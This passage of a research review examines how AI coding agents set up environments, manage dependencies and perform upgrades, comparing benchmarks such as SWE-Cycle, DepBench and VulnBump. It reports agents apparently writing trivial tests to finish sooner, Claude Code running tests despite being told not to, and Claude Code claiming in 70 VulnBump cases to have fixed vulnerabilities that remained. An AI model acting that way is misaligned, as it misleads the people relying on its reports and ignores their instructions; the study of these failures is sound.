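An agent can also work on the wrong problem when an error appears long after its cause. Li and colleagues show this with the Apache Cassandra task, in which HerAgent had to query the running database with `nodetool`, Cassandra's administration tool.

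The third block of HerAgent's script, which installed dependencies and prepared the build, passed its check after a repair. The fourth block then ran without trouble.

In the fifth block, which prepared the test tools, the command `nodetool help` failed. HerAgent reviewed the scripts and logs of the earlier blocks rather than continuing to adjust `nodetool` or the commands just before it. It concluded that the third block had caused the failure, even though that block had passed its check. The third block had installed Cassandra's Python driver, the package that lets Python programs talk to the database, directly from its source code. Some helper packages and files from the Cassandra build were also missing.

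HerAgent restored the image it had saved after the second block. It replaced the driver with a published release, `cassandra-driver==3.29.0`, added the helper packages and made sure the build files were present. It then reran the third, fourth and fifth blocks, which now passed, and went on to the sixth.

Rolling back this far is slow. On three of the four benchmarks, it took 10 to 38 minutes on average, compared with at most 5 minutes for a repair within a block. Most faults don't require a rollback, and Li and colleagues found that 65% to 94% of local repairs, depending on the benchmark, were to the blocks for project dependencies and test tools. On Repo2Run's repositories, successful runs averaged 2.1 repairs and failed runs 7.2, so a long series of repairs in one place may mean the cause is elsewhere.

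### Containers that work but cannot be rebuilt

A setup script can be incomplete even when every test passes, because the agent may have changed the container without adding the change to the script. Suppose an agent writes a script that installs the Python packages for Auralis. Importing sounddevice fails, so the agent installs PortAudio by running a command in the container, and the tests pass. If the agent doesn't add that command to the script, anyone who builds a new container from the script will get the same import error.

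The unrecorded change can be something less visible than an installed library, such as an environment variable, a cached package or the folder the agent was working in. Some changes last only until the shell closes, such as those made by `export PATH=...`, which sets where the shell looks for programs. Arora and colleagues found that OpenHands made temporary changes like this, so installed tools may not work when someone opens a new terminal in the same container.

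HerAgent's clean replay, its final rerun in a fresh container, catches both kinds of omission. Li and colleagues measured how much the recording matters by changing parts of HerAgent and rerunning it on SetupBench's 54 repository tasks with GPT-5.4. The table gives the number of tasks that reached each stage:

| Version of HerAgent | Setup completed | Clean replay worked | Benchmark's check passed |
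|---|---|---|---|
| Full version | 52 | 52 | 49 |
| Does not write repairs into the script | 36 | 20 | 14 |
| Rewrites a failed block instead of repairing it | 52 | 49 | 40 |
| Divides the script into eight arbitrary parts | 39 | 37 | 26 |
| Works command by command and records repairs | 48 | 47 | 42 |
| Works command by command and undoes failed commands | 38 | 37 | 29 |
| Rewrites the whole script after a failure | 30 | 29 | 25 |

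When HerAgent did not write its repairs into the script, final success fell from 90.7% to 25.9%. Li and colleagues attribute this to the loss of the repairs during replay, but that explains only part of the fall. Before any replay, this version had completed 36 setups, compared with 52 for the full version. Of those 36, 16 could not be rebuilt from the script, whereas the full version could rebuild all 52.

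Recording repairs seems to matter more than dividing the work into blocks. The version that worked command by command but recorded its repairs passed 42 tasks, more than any other altered version.

A successful replay proves only that the recorded steps satisfy the agent's own checks, which may be too weak. The version that rewrote failed blocks replayed 49 setups successfully, but only 40 passed the benchmark's check. A script that replays successfully can also fail after later package releases if it doesn't pin package versions.

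### Skills that an issue-fixing test does not exercise

An agent that fixes an issue in a ready-made container also has to read error messages, work out their causes and rerun tests, and it may have to find the right test command. But because someone else has already done the setup, it never has to work out what a project needs, trace a failure back to something it installed earlier, or recognise that a required package can't be obtained. Any software it installs has no effect on its score, because the grading program takes only the patch and applies it in a separate copy of the prepared environment. The test therefore can't show whether the agent would leave a setup that someone else could rebuild.

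In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with a small model, training on fixing issues did little for setup. The model solved 34.4% of Multi-Docker-Eval when trained only on records of Docker builds. Adding records of issue fixing raised this by just 1.2 points, although it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 33.5% to 47.5%. Adding Docker builds to issue-fixing records improved the SWE-bench Verified score by at most 2.3 points, from 49.7% to 51.9%, and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 10.7% to 14.0%. Larger models learn from far more varied data, so their abilities in the two tasks may be more closely linked.

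## The same work with and without a prepared environment

The most direct way to measure what a ready-made container contributes is to give an agent the same work with and without one. The few studies that do this report very different results. In one, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote a perfect fix for 40% of issues in a prepared environment, but fully completed only 12% when it also had to set up the environment and write tests. In another, four models' solve rates fell by an average of about 7 percentage points when the researchers removed the prepared environment. Most of the drop from 40% to 12% comes from the other added work and strict marking, and only a small part comes from setup.

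### Research code with and without a Dockerfile

*CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) is an early comparison that used research code instead of bug reports. It contains 90 scientific papers with their code and data, and questions about the code's output, such as what accuracy a model reached. At the medium level, the agent gets a Dockerfile and instructions for using it. At the hard level, it gets the same questions but only the README, so it has to install the dependencies and work out which command to run. With GPT-4o-mini, the researchers' own agent succeeded on 32.6% of the medium tasks and 16.3% of the hard ones. The best agent reached 21% at the hard level.

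Setup accounts for only part of that gap, because the Dockerfile also spares the agent from working out how to run the code. The result is also out of date. The *Claude Code* entry on the benchmark's leaderboard lists hard-level scores of 46.7% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 77.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. On the leaderboard page *CORE-Bench Hard*, the maintainers declared the benchmark solved after correcting some grading errors by hand. Kapoor announced this on 3 December 2025 in a post reproduced under *Insights* on the same site.

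### SWE-Cycle's three separate tasks and one combined task

Guan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Cycle*, divided the work of resolving an issue into three tasks:

- **Environment.** The agent starts from a base image with an operating system and the language runtime, and has to install everything else the project needs.
- **Fix.** The agent receives the issue and a ready-made container, and has to change the code.
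- **Tests.** The agent receives the issue and a ready-made container in which the code is already fixed, and has to write tests that would have caught the bug.

In a fourth, combined task, the agent receives only the issue and an unprepared repository, and has to do all three parts in one session. It has three hours, compared with 90 minutes for each separate task.

The 489 issues come from a pool of 1,531 in SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers languages other than Python. Guan and colleagues removed 128 issues that a model could fix without seeing the issue text, since it had probably memorised the fix. They removed another 880 that the developers had resolved within a day or without any review comments, and 34 whose tests didn't behave as expected. About 69% of the remaining issues are in Python projects. Each issue already had a working environment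 in its benchmark, so the repositories that benchmark builders gave up on are missing here too.

An ordinary test script can't easily mark the combined task, because each agent writes its own setup and tests. Guan and colleagues instead used SWE-Judge, a judge built on Claude Opus 4.5 that works inside the container the tested agent leaves behind. It gives each part two marks from 0 to 2, one based on reading the agent's files and one based on running them. An agent fully solves a separate task if it gets full marks on both, and the combined task only if it gets full marks on all six.

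People checked samples of the judge's verdicts and agreed with more than 95% of them on every task. The combined scores still depend somewhat on which model is the judge. When Guan and colleagues had two models mark the same work, Claude Opus 4.5 gave full marks to 6.3% of the combined attempts and GPT-5.4 to 4.2%.

The table gives the share of issues each model fully solved with the open-source coding agent OpenCode. The "Product" column is the three separate rates multiplied together.

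| Model | Environment | Fix | Tests | Product | Combined task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.1% | 40.1% | 67.3% | 21.1% | 12.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73.0% | 37.8% | 60.5% | 16.7% | 13.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.8% | 39.7% | 42.1% | 12.0% | 10.8% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61.3% | 34.5% | 52.1% | 11.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66.5% | 28.8% | 46.0% | 8.8% | 6.8% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45.4% | 30.9% | 33.3% | 4.7% | 4.3% |

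No model fully solved more than 14% of the combined tasks. Guan and colleagues conclude that good results in prepared environments greatly overstate how well agents can work on their own.

### What the separate rates predict

A low combined score doesn't by itself show that combining the parts makes them harder. Suppose that success on each part is independent, meaning that solving one part of an issue makes an agent neither more nor less likely to solve the others. Sonnet 4.6 would then fully solve

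0.781 × 0.401 × 0.673 = 21.1%

of the combined tasks, even if it did each part exactly as well as before. About 19 of the 28 points between its 40.1% on fixes and its 12.3% on the combined task therefore follow from having to get three things perfect. For GPT-5.4, the predicted 12.0% is barely above the observed 10.8%.

Setup is also the easiest of the three parts for every model. Requiring perfect tests as well as a perfect fix would lower Sonnet 4.6's rate from 40.1% to 27.0%, and requiring a perfect environment too would lower it to 21.1%. Adding the environment requirement before the test requirement would lower the rate first to 31.3% and then to 21.1%. Depending on the order, the environment requirement lowers the rate by 6 to 9 points and the test requirement by 10 to 13.

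All these rates count only issues that earned full marks, which understates how much of the work the agents completed. Sonnet 4.6 earned 80.5% of the available marks in the combined task, so it must have come close on many of the issues it didn't fully solve.

The independence assumption is probably wrong, in a way that understates how much combining the parts lowers the success rate. Projects that are hard to install may also be hard to fix. If so, an agent's successes on the three parts tend to fall on the same, easier issues, and the expected combined rate is higher than the product of the three separate rates. If the successes overlapped as much as possible, Sonnet 4.6 would score 40.1%.

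Guan and colleagues report results for each source benchmark, which allows a partial correction. Multiplying within each benchmark gives Sonnet 4.6 an expected 39.0% on the issues from SWE-bench Verified, 23.1% on those from Multilingual and 8.5% on those from Pro. The average, weighted by the number of issues, is 24.4%. The same calculation gives 19.4% for GLM-5.1 and 12.8% for GPT-5.4. This leaves a fall of about 12 points for Sonnet 4.6, 6 for GLM-5.1 and 2 for GPT-5.4 that multiplication can't explain.

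Kimi-K2.5 is an exception on the Verified issues, which are all in Python. It scored 0.4% on them, where multiplication predicts 18.0%. On the Multilingual issues it scored 10.2%, close to the expected 12.0%. It probably set up Python projects in a way that the judge repeatedly marked down. Of the environments it got right in the separate task but not in the combined one, most still ran in the combined task and lost marks only when the judge read the setup files.

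### Which parts got worse in the combined task

For each model, Guan and colleagues count the issues where it got full marks on a part in the separate task but not in the combined one (losses), and the reverse (gains). Adding the gains and subtracting the losses roughly estimates how often each part earned full marks within the combined task. The estimate is not exact because the gains leave out cases involving a time limit.

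| Model | Environment, separate → combined | Fix, separate → combined | Tests, separate → combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78% → 70% | 40% → 26% | 67% → 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 73% → 78% | 38% → 28% | 61% → 36% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72% → 73% | 40% → 28% | 42% → 31% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 61% → 33% | 34% → 24% | 52% → 21% |
| Qwen-3.5 | 66% → 71% | 29% → 18% | 46% → 21% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 45% → 36% | 31% → 13% | 33% → 9% |

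Three models set up environments at least as well in the combined task as in the separate one. Every model did worse on fixes and tests, and for most models test scores dropped the most. One reason is that tests are harder to write in the combined task, because the agent no longer starts from correctly fixed code.

Guan and colleagues suspect that agents also write trivial tests to finish sooner, and the times fit this explanation. When the tasks were separate, Sonnet 4.6 took a median of about 8 minutes to set up an environment, 6 to write a fix and 8 to write tests. It took only 12 minutes to do all three together, although it had three hours. GPT-5.4 spent 20 minutes on the environment alone but 11 on the combined task. Telling agents to keep checking their work might therefore recover some of the loss.

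Much of the decline in fixes also comes from how the judge read the code. Excluding timeouts, Sonnet 4.6 lost full marks on 90 fixes that had earned them in the separate task. Of these, 83 still got full marks for running correctly and lost marks only for what the judge saw in the code, such as a missed edge case or changes broader than necessary.

### Different scoring rules in the two settings

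Scores for running the environment rose in the combined task for five of the six models, from 85.0% to 97.6% for Sonnet 4.6 and from 74.4% to 93.2% for GPT-5.4, and fell only for MiniMax-M2.7. Guan and colleagues explain that when agents run their own fix and tests, they discover faults in the environment and go back to repair them. This is plausible because an agent whose only task is setup has less reason to use the environment it has built.

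But the scoring rules also differ. In the rubric for the separate environment task, full marks for execution require the developers' fail-to-pass tests to pass and no other test to break. The combined task requires only that the environment starts, the main packages import or build, and the test runner can find the tests. This check is weaker, so the marks could have risen even if the environments were no better. Guan and colleagues describe the weaker check for the separate task as well elsewhere in the paper, which leaves some doubt about how much the rules differed in practice.

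The two tasks also use different tests to mark the fix. In the separate task, the judge runs the developers' tests, and a fix that fails any of the fail-to-pass tests gets no marks for execution. In the combined task, the judge uses the agent's own tests if they are good enough, and otherwise improves them using the developers' tests. A fix can get full marks if almost all of these tests pass. Sonnet 4.6's execution marks for fixes rose from 57.2% in the separate task to 89.7% in the combined task. Guan and colleagues attribute such gains to the agent's cycle of writing, running and repairing code. However, the agent could also run code in a container in the separate task, so the easier marking probably explains a good part of the rise.

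They also removed one part of the combined task at a time and scored the remaining parts. Whichever part they removed, agents did worse on the others, and removing the tests hurt both the environment and the fix. When a ready-made container replaced the environment part, as it does in the separate tasks, agents did worse on the rest of the work than when they had set up the environment themselves. If setup were the main obstacle, one would expect the container to improve their results.

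SWE-Cycle leaves out some of the difficulty of setup because its base image already contains the language runtime. An agent starting without a runtime could also choose the wrong one, as in the DataHub example.

### The cost of working out the setup again

Even an agent that can set up a project needs time and tokens to do it. *BootstrapAgent* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of both an agent saves when an earlier agent has written down what it learned. The paper's setup agent, also called BootstrapAgent, saves a setup script, commands for checking the environment, and notes on failures and their repairs in a folder inside the repository. It accepts its setup only after a clean replay, and it succeeded on 92.9% of 212 repositories from the ExecutionAgent, Installamatic and Repo2Run benchmarks.

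The researchers then had Claude Code prepare each project twice, once with this folder and once with the folder hidden. Both runs had a limit of 30 minutes and $3, and each began without any memory of earlier conversations. Both also received the same commands for verifying the result, so the agent without the folder at least knew what it had to make work. The table gives medians:

| Benchmark | Time without → with folder | Ratio | Total tokens without → with folder | Ratio |
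|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExecutionAgent | 285 → 112 seconds | 0.39 | 598,000 → 116,000 | 0.19 |
| Installamatic | 338 → 282 seconds | 0.84 | 594,000 → 313,000 | 0.53 |
| Repo2Run | 392 → 310 seconds | 0.79 | 798,000 → 527,000 | 0.66 |
| All three | 346 → 250 seconds | 0.72 | 711,000 → 419,000 | 0.59 |

The savings were largest on ExecutionAgent's multi-language projects, perhaps because an agent can more easily guess the right commands for the Python projects in the other two benchmarks.

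Writing the folder takes a median of about 25 minutes, while each later run saves about a minute and a half. By these medians, the folder would save time overall only after roughly 15 later runs. That could be worthwhile for a project that many agents work on, as long as someone keeps the folder up to date.

This experiment measures cost rather than ability. Fu and colleagues asked the agents to state whether they had succeeded, but don't report success rates for the two conditions. The agents with the folder also didn't start in a ready-made container. Some may have benefited from files left by earlier builds, which the researchers mention as one source of the savings. The written instructions may therefore explain only part of the savings.

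### Removing only the environment

To isolate the effect of a ready-made container, a study has to keep the issue, the agent and the grading the same. Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Dockerless*, while looking for a way to train coding agents without building an environment for every repository. They ran DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi-K2.5, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4 in OpenHands on SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro. They tested each model both in the usual ready-made container and in a minimal Ubuntu container with only a copy of the repository.

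Removing the environment lowered the scores by 3.0 to 13.9 points, or 7.1 on average. GPT-5.4, the strongest of the four models, lost only 3 to 4 points on each benchmark. Smaller models lost more on some benchmarks. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, fell from 59.6% to 50.2% on Verified, from 41.3% to 38.3% on Multilingual and from 32.3% to 26.0% on Pro.

These drops are far smaller than the drop from SWE-Cycle's fix task to its combined task, even though both studies tested GPT-5.4. Zeng and colleagues asked their agents only for a patch, not for tests, and did not grade the agents' environments.

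A small loss could mean that the agents installed what they needed, or that they fixed the bugs without running the project. Zeng and colleagues don't report how often the agents installed anything, so their results can't distinguish between the two possibilities.

### Fixing issues without running the project

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that agents often don't need to run the project. The same agents attempted 200 issues, 100 from SWE-bench Verified and 100 from the smaller SWE-bench Lite, under different rules. In the strictest condition, the agent worked without the project's dependencies and was told in the prompt not to run tests or project scripts. In the freest, it could run anything in the normal container.

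| Agent and model | Issues | Solved without running the project | Solved with no restriction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Lite | 63% | 64% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Verified | 64% | 67% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Lite | 74% | 73% |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | Verified | 73% | 75% |

The average difference is 1.25 points, and none of the four differences is statistically significant. Claude Code sometimes tried to run tests despite the instruction. It solved 67% of the Verified issues when unrestricted and 63% when Lin and colleagues blocked the test commands.

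Memorised fixes could explain some of this, because the issues are old and public. Lin and colleagues found that Claude Code wrote the same patch in both conditions for 24% of issues and Codex for 1%, so the agents were not simply reproducing memorised fixes. A model can still have memorised roughly where a bug was and write a new patch for it.

Running tests also helped the agents less than one might expect. Lin and colleagues looked at the issues that each agent failed in both conditions and on which it had run tests after editing. The agent's own tests had passed at least once in 81% of these cases for Claude Code and in all of them for Codex, even though the patch was wrong.

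An issue-fixing score is therefore a poor way to detect bad setup. An agent that fails to install anything might lose only a few points, because it can often write a correct patch by reading the code. But a developer could not run the project in that environment to check the patch or continue the work.

The environment may matter more in compiled languages, where the compiler catches many mistakes before any test runs. Zeng and colleagues trained one model on attempts made in ready-made containers and another on attempts made in bare Ubuntu, then tested both in ready-made containers. The model trained on container attempts solved 7.0 percentage points more of the Rust issues and 13.3 more of the C issues, while the two models were within 2.5 points of each other in Python. The researchers suspect that compiler messages explain the larger gaps, but caution that results from two languages don't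 prove it. Because only the training environment varied, the experiment is indirect evidence of how the environment affects agents while they work.

### A cleaner comparison

No published study seems to have measured both how much a ready-made container helps an agent with an issue and how well the agent sets up its own environment without one. To measure both, Zeng and colleagues would need to add a third condition in which the agent cannot run the project, as in Lin and colleagues' study, and to check the environment that the agent leaves behind.

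In such an experiment, the same agent would attempt each issue in a ready-made container, on a base image with permission to install software, and on a base image without that permission. The researchers would grade every patch with the developers' hidden tests, as SWE-bench does. Suppose the agent solved 70% of the issues in the first condition, 66% in the second and 65% in the third. Having to set up the project itself would then have lowered the agent's score by 4 percentage points, and its setup would have recovered only 1 of the 5 points that come from being able to run the project.

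The researchers could check the environment separately by applying the developers' fix in the container the agent had prepared and running the hidden tests there. This would show whether the environment works even when the agent's patch is wrong. Rerunning the agent's setup commands from a clean start would show whether someone else could rebuild the environment.

Two factors could distort the result. Setup uses time and tokens, so with equal budgets an agent might fail because it had too little time or too few tokens left to edit the code. Repeating the base-image condition with a larger budget would show how much of the loss came from this. Packages released after the issue can also break old projects, though a cut-off date like SetUpAgent's would mostly prevent that.

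The experiment would also need more issues than Lin and colleagues used. A paired comparison relies on the issues that an agent solves in one condition but not the other. For Claude Code and Codex, these made up 37 of 400 pairs, or about 9%. At that rate, a study would need about 450 issues to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 4 points at the usual 5% significance level. SWE-bench Verified, with 500 issues, is just large enough, but its 12 Python projects would not show what happens in repositories that are harder to build.

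## Declaring, upgrading and building dependencies as part of the coding task

An agent still has to manage dependencies after the project is first installed. If it writes code that uses a new package, it has to declare the package in the manifest. If it upgrades a package, it may have to change the code that calls it, and in a compiled language it may also have to edit the build files. A ready-made container can hide mistakes in this work, because a package the agent forgot to declare may already be installed.

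### Declared, installed and loaded packages

Vangala and Malik measured how accurately agents declare dependencies when they write a project from scratch. They made three lists for each project:

- **Declared:** the packages in the agent's first manifest.
- **Installed:** the packages present once the package manager has worked through the final manifest, including transitive dependencies.
- **Loaded:** the packages whose files the program opened during one run, according to a tracing tool that logs every file a program reads.

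A phantom dependency is one the agent declared but the program didn't load. A hidden dependency is one the program loaded but the agent didn't declare. A surplus dependency, which Vangala and Malik call bloat, is one the package manager installed but the program didn't load.

They also calculate an inflation ratio:

inflation ratio = number of installed packages ÷ number of declared packages.

In the earlier pandas example, the manifest declares one package and pip installs six, so the ratio is 6. Package managers are supposed to install transitive dependencies, so a high ratio isn't a fault. It does mean the length of a manifest is a poor measure of how much outside code a project brings in.

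Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini Code Assist each wrote 50 small programs, such as a spell checker and a QR code reader, in each of Python, Java, JavaScript and C++, for a total of 600 projects. Claude Code then wrote its 200 projects twice more in fresh conversations, which brought the total to 1,000. The prompt described a clean Ubuntu machine with only the language runtime and asked for a manifest of all direct and transitive dependencies with exact versions. The researchers copied each project into such a container by hand and ran it. If it failed, they pasted the error into the conversation, and the agent could make up to ten repairs.

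These are averages over the projects that eventually ran:

| Language | Declared packages that the program loaded | Loaded packages that the agent had declared | Inflation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 94% | 71% | 2.1 |
| Java | 94% | 65% | 4.0 |
| JavaScript | 41% | 26% | 11.4 |

The first manifests left out about 30% of the packages that Python programs loaded and about 75% of those that JavaScript programs loaded. Most of these omissions probably did no harm. In Python, the packages most often left out were `six`, `python-dateutil` and `pytz`, which pip has long installed automatically with pandas. An agent that left them out ignored the instruction to list transitive dependencies, but its project could still run.

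The 41% for JavaScript combines 93% for Claude Code, 21% for Codex and 4% for Gemini. All of Gemini's JavaScript programs ran in the end, and it would be odd if they used almost none of the packages they declared, so the tracing may have missed some.

Tracing can miss packages, partly because it records only what a particular run used. Vangala and Malik give the example of a program that uses one library when started with the option `--matrix` and another with `--json`. If the program is traced only with `--matrix`, the library for `--json` looks like a phantom dependency, but deleting it from the manifest would break the program for anyone who needs `--json`. They assume such cases are rare but did not measure them. Tracing also misses C++ libraries that the compiler builds into the program, so the table leaves out C++.

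### Disagreement between agents and between attempts

The agents rarely chose the same packages for the same task. Vangala and Malik measured agreement between two agents by dividing the number of packages on both agents' lists by the number on at least one. In Python, the most consistent language, every pair of agents averaged below 50%. In JavaScript, Codex and Gemini averaged 7%. Across the four languages, 53% of the pairs of lists shared no packages.

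Claude Code's own dependency lists were no more consistent. Across three attempts at the same task, they averaged 7% to 14% agreement, depending on the language, and were never all the same. Different lists can all be right, because several libraries often do the same job. But a team that has checked one list for security problems or licences has to check the new one if the agent rewrites the program.

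Some of the packages were also unnecessary. Claude Code added an outside package in 92% of the tasks that the researchers identified as solvable with the language's standard library alone.

### First attempts and repairs

Claude Code's projects ran on the first attempt 96% of the time in JavaScript and 86% in Python, but only 36% in C++ and 18% in Java. Gemini did best in JavaScript (84%) and C++ (80%) and worst in Python (32%). With repairs, Claude Code got every project to run, and the other two agents got at least 94% to run in each language. Most repairs took no more than three rounds.

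A system library missing from the container, such as OpenSSL, caused 28 of Claude Code's 32 failed first attempts in C++, 5 of Codex's 28 and none of Gemini's 10. The agents fixed all 33 of these failures once they saw the error.

These failures show roughly how much preinstalled software can change a score. If the container had included the missing libraries, up to 46 of Claude Code's 50 C++ projects (92%) could have run on the first attempt, instead of 18. The real figure would probably be lower, since some projects would then have failed for another reason.

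Vangala and Malik's results don't compare generations of agents, although their abstract says newer agents show no meaningful improvement. The nearest baseline is an earlier study from the same group. *AI-Generated Code Is Not Reproducible (Yet)* (Vangala, Adibifar and colleagues, 2025) had earlier versions of the three agents write 300 projects, of which 205 (68.3%) ran as delivered. Between the two studies, Claude Code's success rate rose from 60% to 96% in JavaScript and fell from 80% to 18% in Java, while Gemini's fell from 100% to 32% in Python. Such large changes in opposite directions probably have more to do with the different tasks and prompts than with the agents, so the two studies can't settle whether newer agents are better at producing projects that run. The later prompt, for example, also asked for exact versions of transitive dependencies, which gave the agents more chances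 to name versions that don't exist or don't work together.

### How installed packages hide undeclared ones

In a hypothetical example, a weather program's manifest lists one package, requests, which fetches web pages. The ready-made container also holds PyYAML, which reads YAML settings files, because whoever built the container installed a documentation tool that needs it. To resolve an issue, the agent has to make the program accept YAML settings. It writes the code, including `import yaml`, but doesn't add PyYAML to the manifest.

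| Where the tests run | Is PyYAML present? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made container | Yes | All tests pass |
| New container built from the manifest | No | `ModuleNotFoundError: No module named 'yaml'` |

An issue-fixing benchmark grades the patch in another copy of the ready-made container, so the agent can get full marks even if someone who installs the program from its manifest gets an error.

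The same thing can happen when an issue does call for a new package. Benchmark builders confirm that the developers' own fix passes in the container, so the container must already hold any package the fix introduced. An agent that chooses the same package passes whether or not it declares it, while one that chooses a different package and declares it correctly may fail if the grading program doesn't reinstall from the manifest. Reinstalling would solve only the second problem, because it adds newly declared packages without removing undeclared ones.

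Package managers can also hide a missing declaration. In one machine-learning project described by Vangala and colleagues, the agent declared scikit-learn, pandas and matplotlib but not numpy, which the code also imported. The project still ran because the declared packages depend on numpy. A project like this can break when a declared package drops a dependency, as when pandas stopped installing pytz by default.

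Undeclared packages caused 10 of the 95 project failures in that study, while bugs in the code caused 50. A ready-made container therefore hides a fault that is fairly uncommon in Python, where pip installs many of the missing packages, but perhaps common in C++, where system libraries often cause problems.

*DI-BENCH* (2025) tests whether a model can infer which packages an existing project needs. It has 581 repositories in Python, Rust, C# and JavaScript, and the 194 largest have 29.7 dependencies on average. The benchmark grades answers by comparing text and by running the project's tests. The tests can reveal an omitted package only if it isn't already installed on the test machine.

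### Adapting code to an upgraded package

Upgrading a package can break a project even when every package is declared correctly. *BeyondSWE* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2026) includes 178 tasks in which the agent has to adapt a project to such an upgrade. The tasks come from 120 repositories and cover 23 widely used packages. In one, the agent has to make a project work with version 1.0 or later of OpenAI's Python package, which changed how a program connects to OpenAI's models. The change also affects connections to models hosted on Microsoft's Azure service, which need different settings.

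The agent works in a container where the new version of the package is already installed, but the project's code still expects the old one. It has to find and change all the code that relies on the old behaviour. The developers' solutions changed an average of 8.4 files and 282 lines, compared with 1.3 files and 12 lines in SWE-bench Verified. To grade a solution, a program applies the agent's changes in a fresh container, restores the original test files and runs the tests. The rule for passing is the same as in SWE-bench.

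Chen and colleagues don't report scores for ordinary bug fixing. The closest comparison within *BeyondSWE* is with two kinds of issue-fixing task, one needing information from other repositories and the other needing specialist scientific or engineering knowledge:

| Agent and model | Migration | Issues needing other repositories | Issues needing specialist knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4, told to use web search | 48.6% | 55.2% | 61.1% |
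| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 44.4% | 46.2% | 41.7% |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 44.4% | 44.0% | 38.9% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.4 | 37.5% | 43.0% | 27.8% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.2 | 34.3% | 33.0% | 23.6% |

Without the search instruction, migration was about as hard as the issues needing other repositories. All three kinds of task seem much harder than SWE-bench Verified. In Lin and colleagues' study, GPT-5.2 solved 75% of 100 Verified issues, though it ran in Codex rather than OpenHands. The extra difficulty can't come from migration itself, because GPT-5.2 did no better on the other two kinds. Larger changes and less familiar projects are more likely reasons.

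These tasks also leave out part of an upgrade. The new version is already installed, so the agent doesn't have to edit the manifest, update the lockfile or resolve version conflicts.

### Changing the version as well as the code

Luo, He and colleagues (2026), in *Update from Hell*, give the agent that work as well. They had audited *BeyondSWE* and found, among other problems, a task labelled as a migration in which the developers had reorganised code and fixed a scoring fault. For their own benchmark, DepBench, they started from 4,660 upgrades that bots such as Dependabot had proposed when new package versions appeared. They kept 203 where a person had to repair the project's code before the upgrade could be merged. The tasks cover JavaScript, Java, Go, Rust and Python.

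The agent starts in a container where the project works with the old version. It receives an instruction to upgrade, can download packages and read their documentation, and has an hour to change both the manifest and the code. Before accepting a task, Luo and colleagues checked the project in four states:

| Package version | Developers' code repair | Tests | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | No | Old | Pass |
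| New | No | New | Fail |
| New | Yes | New | Pass |
| Old | Yes | New | Fail |

The second and third rows show that the upgrade breaks the project and that the repair fixes it. The fourth rules out tasks where the repair would pass the tests without the upgrade.

The best combination of agent and model, GitHub's Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5, solved 100 of the 203 tasks (49.3%). Codex with the same model solved 99 and Claude Code 70. All ten combinations failed on the same 65 tasks.

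Installing the new version was seldom the main difficulty. Two language models labelled the 1,262 failed attempts, and a third settled disagreements. An attempt could have several labels. About 37% were incomplete migrations, and 31% produced the wrong behaviour. Only 17% had a problem with installation or the build, and for Copilot CLI with GPT-5.5 it was 9 of 103 failed attempts. The two models agreed only moderately (κ = 0.52), so these shares are approximate.

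In a typical incomplete migration, a package for working with GitLab had changed the type of its identifiers from `int` to `int64`. Codex and Copilot CLI both updated the part of the project that talks to GitLab, but left in place a helper function that converted the identifiers back to `int`.

Agents do much better when the upgrade is well known and the work has been narrowed down for them. *DepRepair* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 95 upgrades of ten popular libraries, such as moving from version 4 to 5 of JUnit, a Java test library. Codex with GPT-5.5 repaired 87.4% and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 repaired 81.1%, although neither could build the project or run its tests. But the agents received about ten source files chosen in advance and did not have to change the version themselves. Adding the library's raw release notes lowered the two scores to 73.7% and 57.9%,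 which suggests that finding the relevant changes in long notes is itself difficult.

Version numbers are only a rough guide to which upgrades will break code. By convention, a change to the first number, as in 4.2 to 5.0, means that old code may break, while a change to only the second means that it should still work. But among the 157 updates that stopped Java projects compiling in the data for *Agentic Generation of AST Transformation Rules for Fixing Breaking Updates* (2026), 63 changed the second number but not the first, and another 3 changed only a later number.

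### Upgrades that the agent avoids

A project can also pass its tests because the agent never made the necessary upgrade. *VulnBump* (Pasiunaite, McMorrow and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 307 upgrades meant to remove known security vulnerabilities from 43 projects. A program checks in a fresh container that the dependencies install, a security scan no longer finds the targeted vulnerabilities, the project builds, and every test that used to pass still does.

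Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all four checks on 59.6% of the upgrades. Without the security scan, it would have scored about 93%. In 107 of its 124 failures, the vulnerability was still there, and in 70 of those, Claude Code claimed to have fixed it. When it received the scan results and the recommended version, its score rose to 77.5%.

Snyk employs the authors and sells the scanner, and its own repair agent scored highest, at 90.2%, so that ranking needs an independent test. The gap between 93% and 59.6% is still good evidence that build and test results alone aren't enough to tell whether an agent carried out an upgrade.

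Pasiunaite and colleagues also had to find projects that worked before the upgrade. Of 767 candidates, 508 installed with standard commands, and only 199 had tests that ran. The final benchmark therefore leaves out most projects with difficult setups, as issue-fixing benchmarks do.

### Compiling C and C++ projects

With compiled languages, the agent must also get the build system to produce a program. *Build-Bench* (Zhang, Bajaj and colleagues, 2025) started with 385 C and C++ repositories selected at random from GitHub. Experts tried to compile each one and kept the 148 they could compile. For each, they listed the files that a correct build should produce. The agent starts in an Ubuntu container with few packages installed and has to find the instructions, install what is missing and compile the code.

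The researchers' own agent did best, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025:

| Requirement | Projects |
|---|---|
| The build produced some compiled file | 85.2% |
| It produced at least one of the expected files | 73.0% |
| It produced all of the expected files | 67.6% |

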